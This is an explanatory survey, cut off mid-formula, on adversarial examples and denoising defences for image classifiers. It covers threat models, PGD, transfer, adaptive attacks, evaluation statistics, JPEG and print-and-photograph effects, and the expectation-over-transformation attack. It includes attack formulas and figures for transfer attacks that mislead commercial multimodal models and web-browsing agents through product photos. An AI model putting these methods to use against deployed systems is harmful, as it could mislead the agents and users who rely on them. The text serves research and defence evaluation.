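# Denoising defences against adversarial examples: whether they work and how to test them

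## Adversarial examples and defences that clean the input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. A denoising defence, also called a purifier, tries to remove the change before the input reaches the model.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They treated finding one as an optimisation problem, where the goal is the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier output a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. Solving this approximately was enough to find barely visible changes that fooled AlexNet, an image classifier, which labelled every altered picture they displayed an ostrich.

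The damage a change does to a network's accuracy depends on its direction, meaning which pixels get brighter and which get darker, as well as its size. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly. Their deliberate changes had roughly a sixteenth of that amplitude and reduced the accuracy of the networks they targeted to zero.

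### How much the attacker may change

An attacker with no limit could replace the picture with another one, so researchers set a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. They usually measure the change in one of two ways.

The ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel value separately. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest step is 1/255. A budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 must stay between 112 and 128. All the values in the image can change by the full amount at once.

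The ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with no separate cap on any single pixel. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker could change one value by half its range and leave the rest alone, or spread smaller changes across many values. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values, so spreading the budget evenly would change each by a little over 2/255. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.7, more than three times the budget.

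These are the usual settings for CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models at 8/255 and at ℓ2 0.5 on small images, and at 4/255 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Some attackers don't need to stay invisible. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also allows 64/255 for product photos on a web-shop page, where a shopper would notice the change but still recognise the product. A test becomes meaningless if the attacker may change every pixel by half its range, because that is enough to turn any image into a uniform grey.

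### Building an attack: one step, then many

Training a neural network lowers a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Training does this by adjusting the network's weights. An attacker can run the same machinery with the weights held fixed, adjusting the image instead and pushing the loss up. The simplest version is the gradient sign attack, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

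$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $J$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each value in the image increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and $\epsilon$ is the ℓ∞ budget. So every value moves by the full $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss.

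Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small steps do so much harm. Suppose a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If $n$ values each move by $\epsilon$ in the direction of their weight's sign, and the weights have average size $m$, the sum shifts by $\epsilon m n$. For a CIFAR-10 image with $\epsilon = 8/255$, the shift is about 96 times the average weight size. If the signs were random instead, the changes would mostly cancel, and with weights of similar size the typical shift would be under 2 times the size of one weight. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. On MNIST, their one-step attack with a large budget of 0.25 gave one network an error rate of 89.4%.

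One step is a crude way to climb. The gradient describes the loss at the original image, and the slope may be quite different eight steps away. As Carlini and Wagner point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the gradient sign attack is meant to be fast rather than optimal. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and computes a fresh gradient at each:

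$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The image after $t$ steps is $x^t$, the step size is $\alpha$, and $L$ is again the loss. $S$ is the set of changes the budget allows. If a step leaves the permitted region around the original image, the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves the result back to the nearest permitted point. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping each pixel value. Suppose a pixel value starts at 120, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. Four upward steps take it to 128. A fifth would take it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. Attackers often start from a random point inside the budget and may restart several times.

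*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports how accuracy falls as an attack takes more steps. A CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, meaning that it classified that share of unaltered images correctly. With the attack budget fixed at 8/255, the same network classified 56.1% of images correctly under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still gets right under a stated attack, is therefore an upper estimate, since a better attack can only lower it.

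Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. The result is decent evidence for this when the target is a bare classifier, whose gradients anyone with the weights can compute. It may not apply when a denoiser processes the input first, because some denoisers have no useful gradient.

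### Attacks that transfer between models

The attacks above need the model's weights. An attacker without them can build the adversarial example on a different model and hope the attack transfers, meaning it also works on the target.

Szegedy and colleagues found early on that adversarial examples transfer between networks. They split the MNIST training images into two disjoint halves and trained separate networks on each. Adversarial examples made for a network trained on one half, scaled up somewhat, caused a 43% error rate in a network trained on the other half, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. At their original, minimal size, the same examples caused only 5.9% error, so effective transfer required a larger perturbation. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow used transfer against commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and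 Google.

Transfer attacks still work on current systems, so keeping a model's weights secret is evidently not much of a defence. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, optimised images only against openly available image encoders. At a budget of 16/255, ten frontier commercial models described a scene of the attacker's choosing 77.1% of the time. At 8/255, the rate was 47.7% on six of those models. A different transfer attack, in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), succeeded 66.7% of the time on average across five newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

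### Putting a denoiser in front

If the trouble is a small unwanted change to the image, the obvious remedy is to take the change out:

$$\text{prediction} = \text{classifier}(\text{denoiser}(\text{input}))$$

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, write this as $h(g(x))$, where $g$ is the denoiser and $h$ is the classifier. The denoiser has to remove the adversarial change and keep enough of the picture for the classifier to recognise it. Its output should also look like the images the classifier trained on, since otherwise the classifier will make mistakes even without an attacker.

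A large part of the appeal is that the classifier stays as it is, so an operator can protect a model that would be expensive to retrain or that somebody else trained. One denoiser may also work for several classifiers. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained a denoiser with one ImageNet classifier and put it in front of another. Under attacks transferred from a third model at 16/255, the second classifier's accuracy was 48.6% without a denoiser, 72.7% with this one, and 74.6% with one trained for that classifier. The attacks took no account of either denoiser, which makes both look more effective than they are. Lin and colleagues argue that a plug-in purifier is a natural first line of defence for AI agents that read web pages and act on them, because any supplier of a product photo can prepare an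 attack on the open model behind such an agent.

Purifiers are also attractive because they may work against many attacks and with many classifiers. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, argue that a purifier built from a generative model assumes nothing about the form of the attack or the classifier, and so can protect existing classifiers against unseen threats. Many purifiers are trained without such assumptions, but not all. Liao and colleagues trained theirs on about 210,000 images, mostly ones they had attacked with one-step and repeated gradient sign methods, and one of the two variants in *FlowPure* (2025) also uses knowledge of existing attacks. Even when a purifier is trained without reference to any attack, it is not guaranteed to withstand all of them.

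### Three families of denoiser

Fixed image processing is the oldest approach and needs the least computation. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, JPEG compression discards fine detail, and bit-depth reduction rounds colours to fewer levels (Guo and colleagues used 3 bits, which leaves eight levels per colour channel). Guo and colleagues also tested image quilting, a more elaborate method that rebuilds the picture from a library of a million small patches of clean photographs. The output contains no pixel the attacker has changed, but the attacker's pixels still determine which patches the algorithm selects.

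Some defences train a denoising network on pairs of attacked images and their clean originals. The network learns to estimate the adversarial change, which the defence then subtracts from the input. Liao and colleagues entered a denoiser of this kind in a 2017 competition on adversarial defences and finished first of 107 teams.

Some defences use a generative model to redraw the image. The model has learned what ordinary pictures look like, and the defence uses it to produce one close to the input, which is meant to remove the adversarial change. Researchers have tried most kinds of image generator, but diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into pictures step by step, now dominate. A diffusion purifier adds random noise to the input and has the model remove it. Lin and colleagues sorted the available defences for models that take both images and text into fixed transformations and two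 sorts of diffusion purifier, with no separate class for trained denoising networks.

These defences all reduce accuracy on clean inputs. Lin and colleagues found that one diffusion purifier lowered an agent's accuracy on questions about text in photographs by 35.7 percentage points. The purifier shrinks its input to 256 × 256 pixels, as its original design prescribes, and this made the small print illegible.

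### Changing the classifier instead

The main rival to denoising is adversarial training, which leaves the input alone and alters the classifier. At each training step the procedure attacks the current network and then trains it on the results. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change $\delta$ with the highest loss. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing weights that minimise this worst-case loss, averaged over the data.

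Robust accuracy has improved slowly. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trace the best result on CIFAR-10 from 44% for the network of Mądry and colleagues to 71% six years later. The top model in Bunzel's survey reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% clean accuracy. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues also found that extra computation helps less with robustness than it does in ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) similarly concludes that further advances need better algorithms and architectures, not just scale.

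Models made robust in this way are less accurate on clean inputs. Bunzel puts the average loss at 3.5 to 17.5 points compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, depending on the dataset and budget. Adversarial training also protects poorly against attacks not used in training, which *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives as a reason to prefer purification.

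It is hard to tell from the published numbers whether purification is the better choice. *NADD* (2026), which describes a diffusion purifier, reports 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet and calls this a record for both purification and adversarial training, yet the 30 ImageNet models in Bunzel's survey average 46.69%. Differences in classifier, budget or attack could explain the mismatch. Differences in attack are the hardest to account for, because adding a denoiser changes what an effective attack requires. Guo and colleagues attributed the strength of their best defences to randomness and to steps with no usable gradient, which make the defences difficult to get around. But adversarial examples can be plentiful even when they are hard to find with current attacks, so high measured accuracy doesn't show that few exist. A test of a denoiser therefore has to show whether it protects against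 attacks in general or only against the particular perturbations that were tried.

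## Stating the claim: what the attacker knows and how success is counted

Nobody can test the claim that a denoiser "makes a classifier robust", because it leaves out who is attacking and how much they may change the input. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) ask for specific claims, such as 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full white-box access and is limited to an ℓ∞ distortion of 0.031 (about 8/255). An attack that reduces accuracy to 70% under those conditions would refute that claim.

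A threat model is the set of assumptions about the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides it into goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal is usually either any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Any wrong label is easier to get, so a defence ought to withstand untargeted attacks. The main capability is the perturbation budget, which limits how much the attacker can change the input. Critics also have to keep to the threat model. If a defence is claimed to resist ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that needs a larger change doesn't refute the claim, though it may show that the defence has little practical use.

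### What the attacker knows

An oblivious attacker does not know that a denoiser will process the image first, and so builds the attack against the classifier alone. This attacker may still have the classifier's weights.

A transfer attacker lacks the target's weights and sends it no queries. The attacker works instead on another model, which *Defense That Attacks* (2025) calls the surrogate. Such an attacker can still know a good deal about the defence. In one setting that Carlini and Wagner tested in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), the attacker knows the type of defence and how the defender trained it, trains a copy on similar data, and attacks the copy.

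A query-only attacker can't see the weights either, but can send images to the target and adjust them based on its outputs. The threat model should specify whether those outputs include the probability of each class or only the top label, since probabilities give the attacker much more information.

A white-box attacker knows the architecture and weights of both the classifier and the denoiser. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker knows the distribution of the noise but not the values drawn in a particular run. A white-box attacker can do anything that attackers who know less can do, so a defence that withstands every white-box attack also withstands theirs. Withstanding their attacks doesn't guarantee that a defence will withstand white-box ones.

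Carlini and Wagner's results show how much the attacker's knowledge can matter. One defence they tested was a handwritten-digit classifier with an extra output class for adversarial examples. It flagged 98.5% of attacks built without knowledge of the defence. When they attacked the defended classifier directly, every attack succeeded, and the average ℓ2 size of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. This defence detects attacks rather than removing them, but a denoiser tested only against attackers unaware of it could fail in the same way.

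### Why the attack has to be adaptive

An adaptive attack is designed for a specific defence after that defence has been fully specified, and is restricted only by the threat model. White-box access, by contrast, describes what the attacker knows. An evaluator who has all the weights can still run standard PGD against the bare classifier, without using what they know about the denoiser.

Security claims should be tested with adaptive attacks because real attackers choose their method after the defender has chosen a defence. Standard attacks were designed for ordinary networks and earlier defences, and may fail on a new defence only because they need a small modification. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to an oblivious attacker a bare minimum that gives no indication of how a defence will do against later attacks. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) applies the same rule, classifying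 tests of a fixed perturbation against a fixed defence as non-adaptive and unable to support a claim about an attacker who knows the defence. If the developers change the defence after the test, they need to test the new version with a new adaptive attack.

An attack described as adaptive can still be weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks, yet Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences using known techniques. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. A reader should therefore look for an explanation of why the attack suits the particular denoiser. A suitable attack usually targets the denoiser and the classifier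 together.

### When a weaker attacker is a fair assumption

Some attackers don't have the model's weights. Carlini and colleagues accept that a spam detector whose attackers can't access the model needs a different evaluation from a test of worst-case behaviour. But they insist on Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that the defender should assume the attacker knows how the system works. The defender may keep a small piece of information secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

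Fresh random noise on every run meets both conditions. A fixed random vector that the defender adds to every classifier output does not, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The weights of a trained denoiser seem a poor secret by this standard, since replacing them requires retraining the denoiser.

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) argue that the white-box assumption is unrealistic and consider a weaker attacker, who transfers adversarial examples from publicly available models. Their tests covered 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms. Against the strongest of these attacks, their defence kept 62% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model. Its clean accuracy was 78%, only two points below that of an undefended model. The result is useful to an operator who can keep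 the weights private and prevent attackers from experimenting with queries. But Athalye and colleagues think any convincing threat model should at least allow queries and reveal the architecture and training algorithm. The 62% is not comparable with a score from a white-box test.

Limiting the attacker's computing time is harder to justify. *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) presents slow attacks as an advantage of its defence. On eight GPUs, one adaptive test took two days, compared with less than a day for an earlier diffusion purifier. Athalye and colleagues reject this reasoning. They say that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not by itself make a defence more robust. The attacker has to compute for longer, but that is not evidence that fewer adversarial examples exist.

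### Clean and robust accuracy

Let $f$ be the whole defended system, denoiser included, and let the test set contain $n$ images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\delta\in S}\;\mathbf{1}[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i]$$

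As before, $S$ is the set of changes $\delta$ that the budget allows. The minimum is 1 only if the system gets the image right under every permitted change, and a single failure makes it 0. Making no change is also permitted, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. (These definitions assume that $f$ always gives the same answer for the same input. A defence that uses randomness needs further rules about repeated runs.)

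A measured score is only an upper bound on the true score. The formula takes the minimum over all changes in $S$, but an attack tries only some of them, and the minimum over some is at least as large as the minimum over all. A high score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers*.

The bound can be far above the true value. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine defences that do extra computation on each input, including seven that purify it. All nine scored lower than their developers had reported. The score of one purifier that uses a generative model fell from 69.71% to 33.7%, which is still only an upper bound.

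Robust accuracy also depends on which images are in the denominator. Some papers count only the images that the system classified correctly before the attack. A system with 80% clean accuracy and 40% robust accuracy over all images would score 50% by that method.

### Scoring by the best attack on each image

Evaluators normally run several attacks, and how they combine the results affects the score. Suppose attack A breaks images 1 to 4 of ten, and attack B breaks images 4 to 7. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy. But a real attacker could use whichever one works on the image at hand, and together they break images 1 to 7, leaving 30%. The evaluator should therefore count an image as robust only if it survives every attack:

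$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{a\in A}\;\mathbf{1}[f(a(x_i))=y_i]$$

Here $A$ is the set of attacks, and $a(x_i)$ is the image that attack $a$ produces from $x_i$. In the example, reporting the lowest average for any single attack would give 60%.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built this rule into AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. One CIFAR-10 model they tested had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. The four attacks separately left it with 79.28%, 39.99%, 32.34% and 20.44%, and together they left 18.50%. The first attack failed on every image, since the model's clean accuracy was also 79.28%. An evaluator using only that attack would have concluded that the model was perfectly robust.

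The combined score is usually close to the best single attack's score, so combining attacks mainly protects against choosing a bad one. AutoAttack lowered the reported score by more than 10 points for 13 of 49 models. It is still a fixed set of attacks, and Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test.

### How many images

Sampling error is a separate problem from weak attacks. If the true score on a large population of images is $p$ and the evaluator tests $n$ of them at random, the measured score will fall within about

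$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

of $p$ in 95% of such samples. With $p$ near 50% and 256 images, this comes to 6.1 percentage points. It is about 3 points with 1,000 images and 1 point with 10,000. More images don't correct for a weak attack, which biases the score upwards however many images there are.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) tested diffusion purifiers on sets of 256 images, as earlier work had done. When two of their attacks differed by 1.17 points, they noted that the gap was three images and called it statistically insignificant.

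Comparing two attacks or two defences is more precise when both are tested on the same images, because only the images where the outcomes differ matter. Even so, a gap of one or two points on 256 images is very weak evidence of a real difference. A gap of about one point is most convincing when the outcomes differ on only three images and all three favour the same side. But if three outcomes differ, all three will favour the same side by chance a quarter of the time. With five images, a gap of just under two points, this would still happen about 6% of the time.

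### Limits on pixels and limits on visible difference

A pixel limit is easy to state and check, and it lets readers compare defences. But it's a crude guide to what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change values near sharp edges by far more than 8/255, and hardly anyone would see the difference. Carlini and colleagues concede that pixel limits match real threats poorly. They argue that the limits are still useful because a system that fails under small pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks, though a system that withstands small changes may not withstand those attacks.

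The alternative is to limit visible difference directly. Kassis and colleagues used LPIPS, a measure that compares how a neural network responds to two images and is meant to track human judgements of similarity. Their attack changes neighbouring pixels smoothly, with an LPIPS limit of 0.05 and no pixel limit. They tested it on an ImageNet classifier defended by a diffusion purifier. The defence purified each image eight times and took the most common label. Accuracy was 29.69% under a standard attack with a pixel limit of 4/255 and zero under the smooth attack.

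This suggests that a claim made for 4/255, while not refuted, is of limited use to someone whose attackers only need to avoid being noticed. The threshold for a perceptual limit is hard to choose. If it is too generous, visibly altered images count as successful attacks and the defence looks worse than it is. For this reason, Kassis and colleagues took their threshold from earlier work. I think it is sensible to report a pixel limit for comparison and add a perceptual one when the attack must go unnoticed by human viewers.

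The size of the limit matters as well as its type. Scionis and colleagues plot robust accuracy against the budget $\epsilon$, where robust accuracy is the share of images for which the smallest change that fools the classifier is larger than $\epsilon$. When they varied the ℓ2 budget for 20 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, 17 moved by at least five places in the ranking, so a defence that leads at one budget may not lead at others.

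### What the defence costs

Robust accuracy should be reported alongside clean accuracy. Suppose a purifier lowers clean accuracy from 95% to 89% and raises accuracy on attacked images from 0% to 40%. If all errors are equally harmful, the purifier is worth using only when more than about 13% of images are attacked. If attacks are much rarer than that, it is worth using only when a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

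The classifier's score without the purifier also belongs in the report. Croce and colleagues found that four of the nine defences they tested made an already robust classifier slightly less robust. In the clearest case, a purifier lowered robust accuracy from 49.3% to 43.8% and made each prediction 40 times slower. The nine defences slowed prediction by factors ranging from 2 to 518.

Diffusion purifiers can be faster than this suggests. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) calls conventional ones impractical for real-time use and describes a version that purifies an ImageNet picture in 0.1 seconds on a GPU. Speed also affects the quality of the evidence, because attacking a slow defence takes a lot of compute, so evaluators tend to use fewer images or attack steps. Kassis and colleagues tested more combinations of purifier and classifier on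 fewer images, accepting a wider margin of error.

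## How ordinary image processing breaks a fixed attack

An adversarial image may be altered after the attacker finishes it and before it reaches a classifier. A website may compress it, or someone may print it and photograph the print. These changes often undo the attack, even when nobody intended them as a defence. This effect is the easiest evidence to collect in favour of a denoiser, but it is also easy to overinterpret.

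### The destruction rate

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, asked whether adversarial examples still work when the classifier sees them through a camera. They defined the destruction rate of a transformation $T$ as

$$d = \frac{\sum_{k} C(x_k, y_k)\;\overline{C(x_k^{adv}, y_k)}\;C(T(x_k^{adv}), y_k)}{\sum_{k} C(x_k, y_k)\;\overline{C(x_k^{adv}, y_k)}}$$

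Here $C(x, y)$ is 1 if the classifier gives image $x$ the label $y$ and 0 otherwise, and the bar swaps 1 and 0. The denominator counts the images that the classifier gets right when clean and wrong after the attack. The numerator counts how many of those it gets right again once $T$ has changed the attacked image. Suppose a classifier recognises 80 of 100 clean images and an attack makes it fail on 70 of those 80. If blurring restores the correct label on 49 of the 70, the destruction rate of blurring is 49/70, or 70%.

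An attacked image counts towards the destruction rate only if the transformation restores the correct label. If an attacker wanted "rifle" and the blurred image is classified as "shield", the attack has missed its target, but the image still doesn't count. The rate also doesn't measure how much the transformation harms clean images, so it has to be read alongside clean accuracy.

### Printing and photographing

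Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with the one-step gradient sign attack, a basic iterative attack (PGD without the random start), and an iterative attack targeting the class with the lowest predicted probability. They printed the resulting images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a handheld phone, in normal indoor light and with the camera pointing roughly straight at the page. Software used QR codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photo and crop the individual pictures from it.

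Each experiment used 102 images. Some sets were random. For others, Kurakin and colleagues selected images on which the attack had already succeeded, with the classifier at least 80% confident in its wrong answer. The destruction rates were:

| Attack | Random images, budget 16/255 | Random images, budget 2/255 | Selected images, budget 16/255 | Selected images, budget 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
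| One-step | 12.5% | 61.1% | 5.1% | 49.5% |
| Basic iterative | 40.4% | 71.7% | 60.0% | 80.8% |
| Least likely class | 72.2% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 93.1% |

The individual figures are rough. For the one-step attack on random images at 16/255, the rate is based on only about 50 images, so each one changes it by about two percentage points. But the overall pattern is clear enough that small perturbations are more fragile than large ones, and the iterative attacks are more fragile than the one-step attack.

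Surprisingly, for the iterative attacks at 16/255, the selected images were easier to destroy than random ones, even though they had fooled the classifier with high confidence. For the one-step attack, the selected images were harder to destroy, as one would expect. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods often reach very high confidence by making subtle adjustments that depend on each other, and that photographing the image destroys these adjustments.

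Printing and photographing adversarial images can reverse which attack is stronger. On random images with a perturbation size of 16/255, the classifier's accuracy under the least-likely-class attack rose from 1.0% before printing to 60.0% after printing and photographing. Its accuracy under the one-step attack barely changed, from 36.3% to 36.4%.

### Brightness, blur, noise and compression

Printing and photographing changes many things at once, so Kurakin and colleagues also applied simpler transformations, one at a time, to adversarial versions of 1,000 images made with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the one-step and basic iterative examples, and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, up to 80–90% for the iterative attacks, but no transformation destroyed every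 example.

Changing the brightness or contrast has little effect, which makes sense because the adversarial pattern keeps its shape except where pixels hit the limits of the range. Brightening adds the same amount to every pixel, and raising the contrast multiplies every difference between pixels by the same factor. Blurring, however, mostly cancels out a pattern that alternates between +8 and −8 from one pixel to the next.

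Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, tested JPEG alone and varied the attack budget. They ran the one-step attack on OverFeat, an ImageNet classifier with 58% accuracy on clean images, then saved the attacked images as JPEGs at quality 75. With a budget of 1/255, the attack reduced accuracy to 23% and compression raised it to 48%. At 5/255, compression raised accuracy from 11% to 26%, and at 10/255 only from 9% to 17%. Even the largest perturbation was barely visible, so Dziugaite and colleagues concluded that JPEG was far from a solution.

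Dziugaite and colleagues also checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have worked as well. For each attacked image, they shuffled the changes JPEG had made to the pixel values into random positions, then added them to the attacked image. Accuracy at 1/255 fell to 7%, lower than with no processing, so compression must have removed something specific. They proposed that natural photographs occupy a small region among all possible arrays of pixels, that adversarial changes push an image out of this region, and that JPEG pulls it part of the way back. They said they did not yet understand why JPEG works for small perturbations.

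### Lost detail and shifted pixels

JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine checkerboards (high frequencies). It then divides the strength of each pattern by a preset number, usually larger for finer patterns because people are less sensitive to them, and rounds the result to a whole number, which causes nearly all of the information loss.

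Suppose the preset number for one fine pattern is 40. A clean block has a strength of 5, and the attack raises it to 15. Both round to zero, so JPEG removes the attack on this pattern. If the attack had raised the strength to 45, JPEG would have stored it as 40 and most of the change would have survived. This fits the finding that larger perturbations resist compression. Rounding can also magnify a change. If an attack raises a strength from 15 to 25, the stored value goes from 0 to 40.

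*The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel, 2018) compared the two formats on 1,000 ImageNet images. JPEG2000 is a later format that doesn't split the image into blocks and distorts it less at high compression. A basic iterative attack at 15/255 left Inception v3 with 1.6% accuracy. Light JPEG compression raised this to only 3.1%, and much heavier compression to 45.2%. Compressing further lowered accuracy to 39.3%, presumably because it degraded the image itself. When the researchers made the files as small as their software allowed, accuracy was 51.1% with JPEG2000 and 22.9% with JPEG.

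They attribute the gain mainly to the loss of high frequencies. The results fit that explanation but don't isolate it, because heavy compression changes other things too. Their tables also leave out clean images, so we don't know how much such heavy compression lowers accuracy on them.

Resizing, rotating and cropping instead change where the pixels fall. If the image is shifted sideways by half a pixel, each new pixel is the average of two old neighbours, so the earlier pattern alternating between +8 and −8 vanishes while the broad shapes hardly change. Shifting by a whole pixel keeps the values but moves the pattern away from the positions the attacker optimised it for. Many modern image models cut the picture into a fixed grid of squares, so the shifted pattern falls differently across them.

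### The dispute over road signs

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued that if a change of viewpoint breaks an attack, a moving car might be safe without any defence, since it sees a sign from many distances. They attacked YOLO, an object detector, which has to find objects in a scene as well as name them. They altered pictures of stop signs with a very large budget of 51/255, printed them, and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres.

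At half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered prints and 29% of those altered by the iterative attack. At one and a half metres, it detected 28% and 27%. The attack made almost no difference at that distance, but the detector also missed most of the unaltered prints, so this isn't a very demanding test. By contrast, one-step attacks built against a separate sign classifier produced coarser patterns, which hid the sign from YOLO better from further away.

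Lu and colleagues then attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely got the altered signs wrong. In one run it labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames and correctly in the rest. They suggested that a car could take a majority vote over recent frames. They also admitted that much of their attack targeted irrelevant outputs of the detector, which may have made it weak. They asked whether anyone could build an example that works under most viewing conditions, and wrote that adversarial examples might be reduced to a curiosity if nobody could.

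Evtimov and colleagues soon altered stop signs with posters and stickers so that they fooled a classifier from various distances and angles. In October 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues) tested two standard detectors on that group's images and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

Lu and colleagues explained that the classifier had received an easy version of the problem. Its pictures were already cropped closely around the sign and resized to 32 × 32 pixels, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to place its own box around the sign, and does so imprecisely, so an adversarial pattern would have to work at many positions within the box. That's a fair point, but Evtimov and colleagues hadn't built their signs to fool either detector, so Lu and colleagues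 were testing a transferred attack. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that could fool a detector, and said that such objects might exist.

### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, accepted that standard attacks lose their effect when the viewpoint changes. Their answer was to build the changes of viewpoint into the attack. The method, expectation over transformation or EOT, looks for one image that works on average over many random transformations:

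$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x'))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[d(t(x'), t(x))\right] < \epsilon$$

$\mathcal{T}$ is the distribution of transformations that the attacker expects, and $t$ is a random draw from it, such as a rotation by 12 degrees with slightly dimmer light. $P$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen label. The constraint limits the average distance $d$ between the altered and original images *after* the transformation, since a viewer will see the transformed image.

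Nobody can average over every possible transformation, so the attack works with samples:

1. Draw $k$ random transformations $t_1, \dots, t_k$.
2. Apply each one to the current image, and compute how the log-probability of the target label would change with each original pixel value.
3. Average the $k$ gradients and take a small step:

$$g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_{x'} \log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t_i(x'))$$

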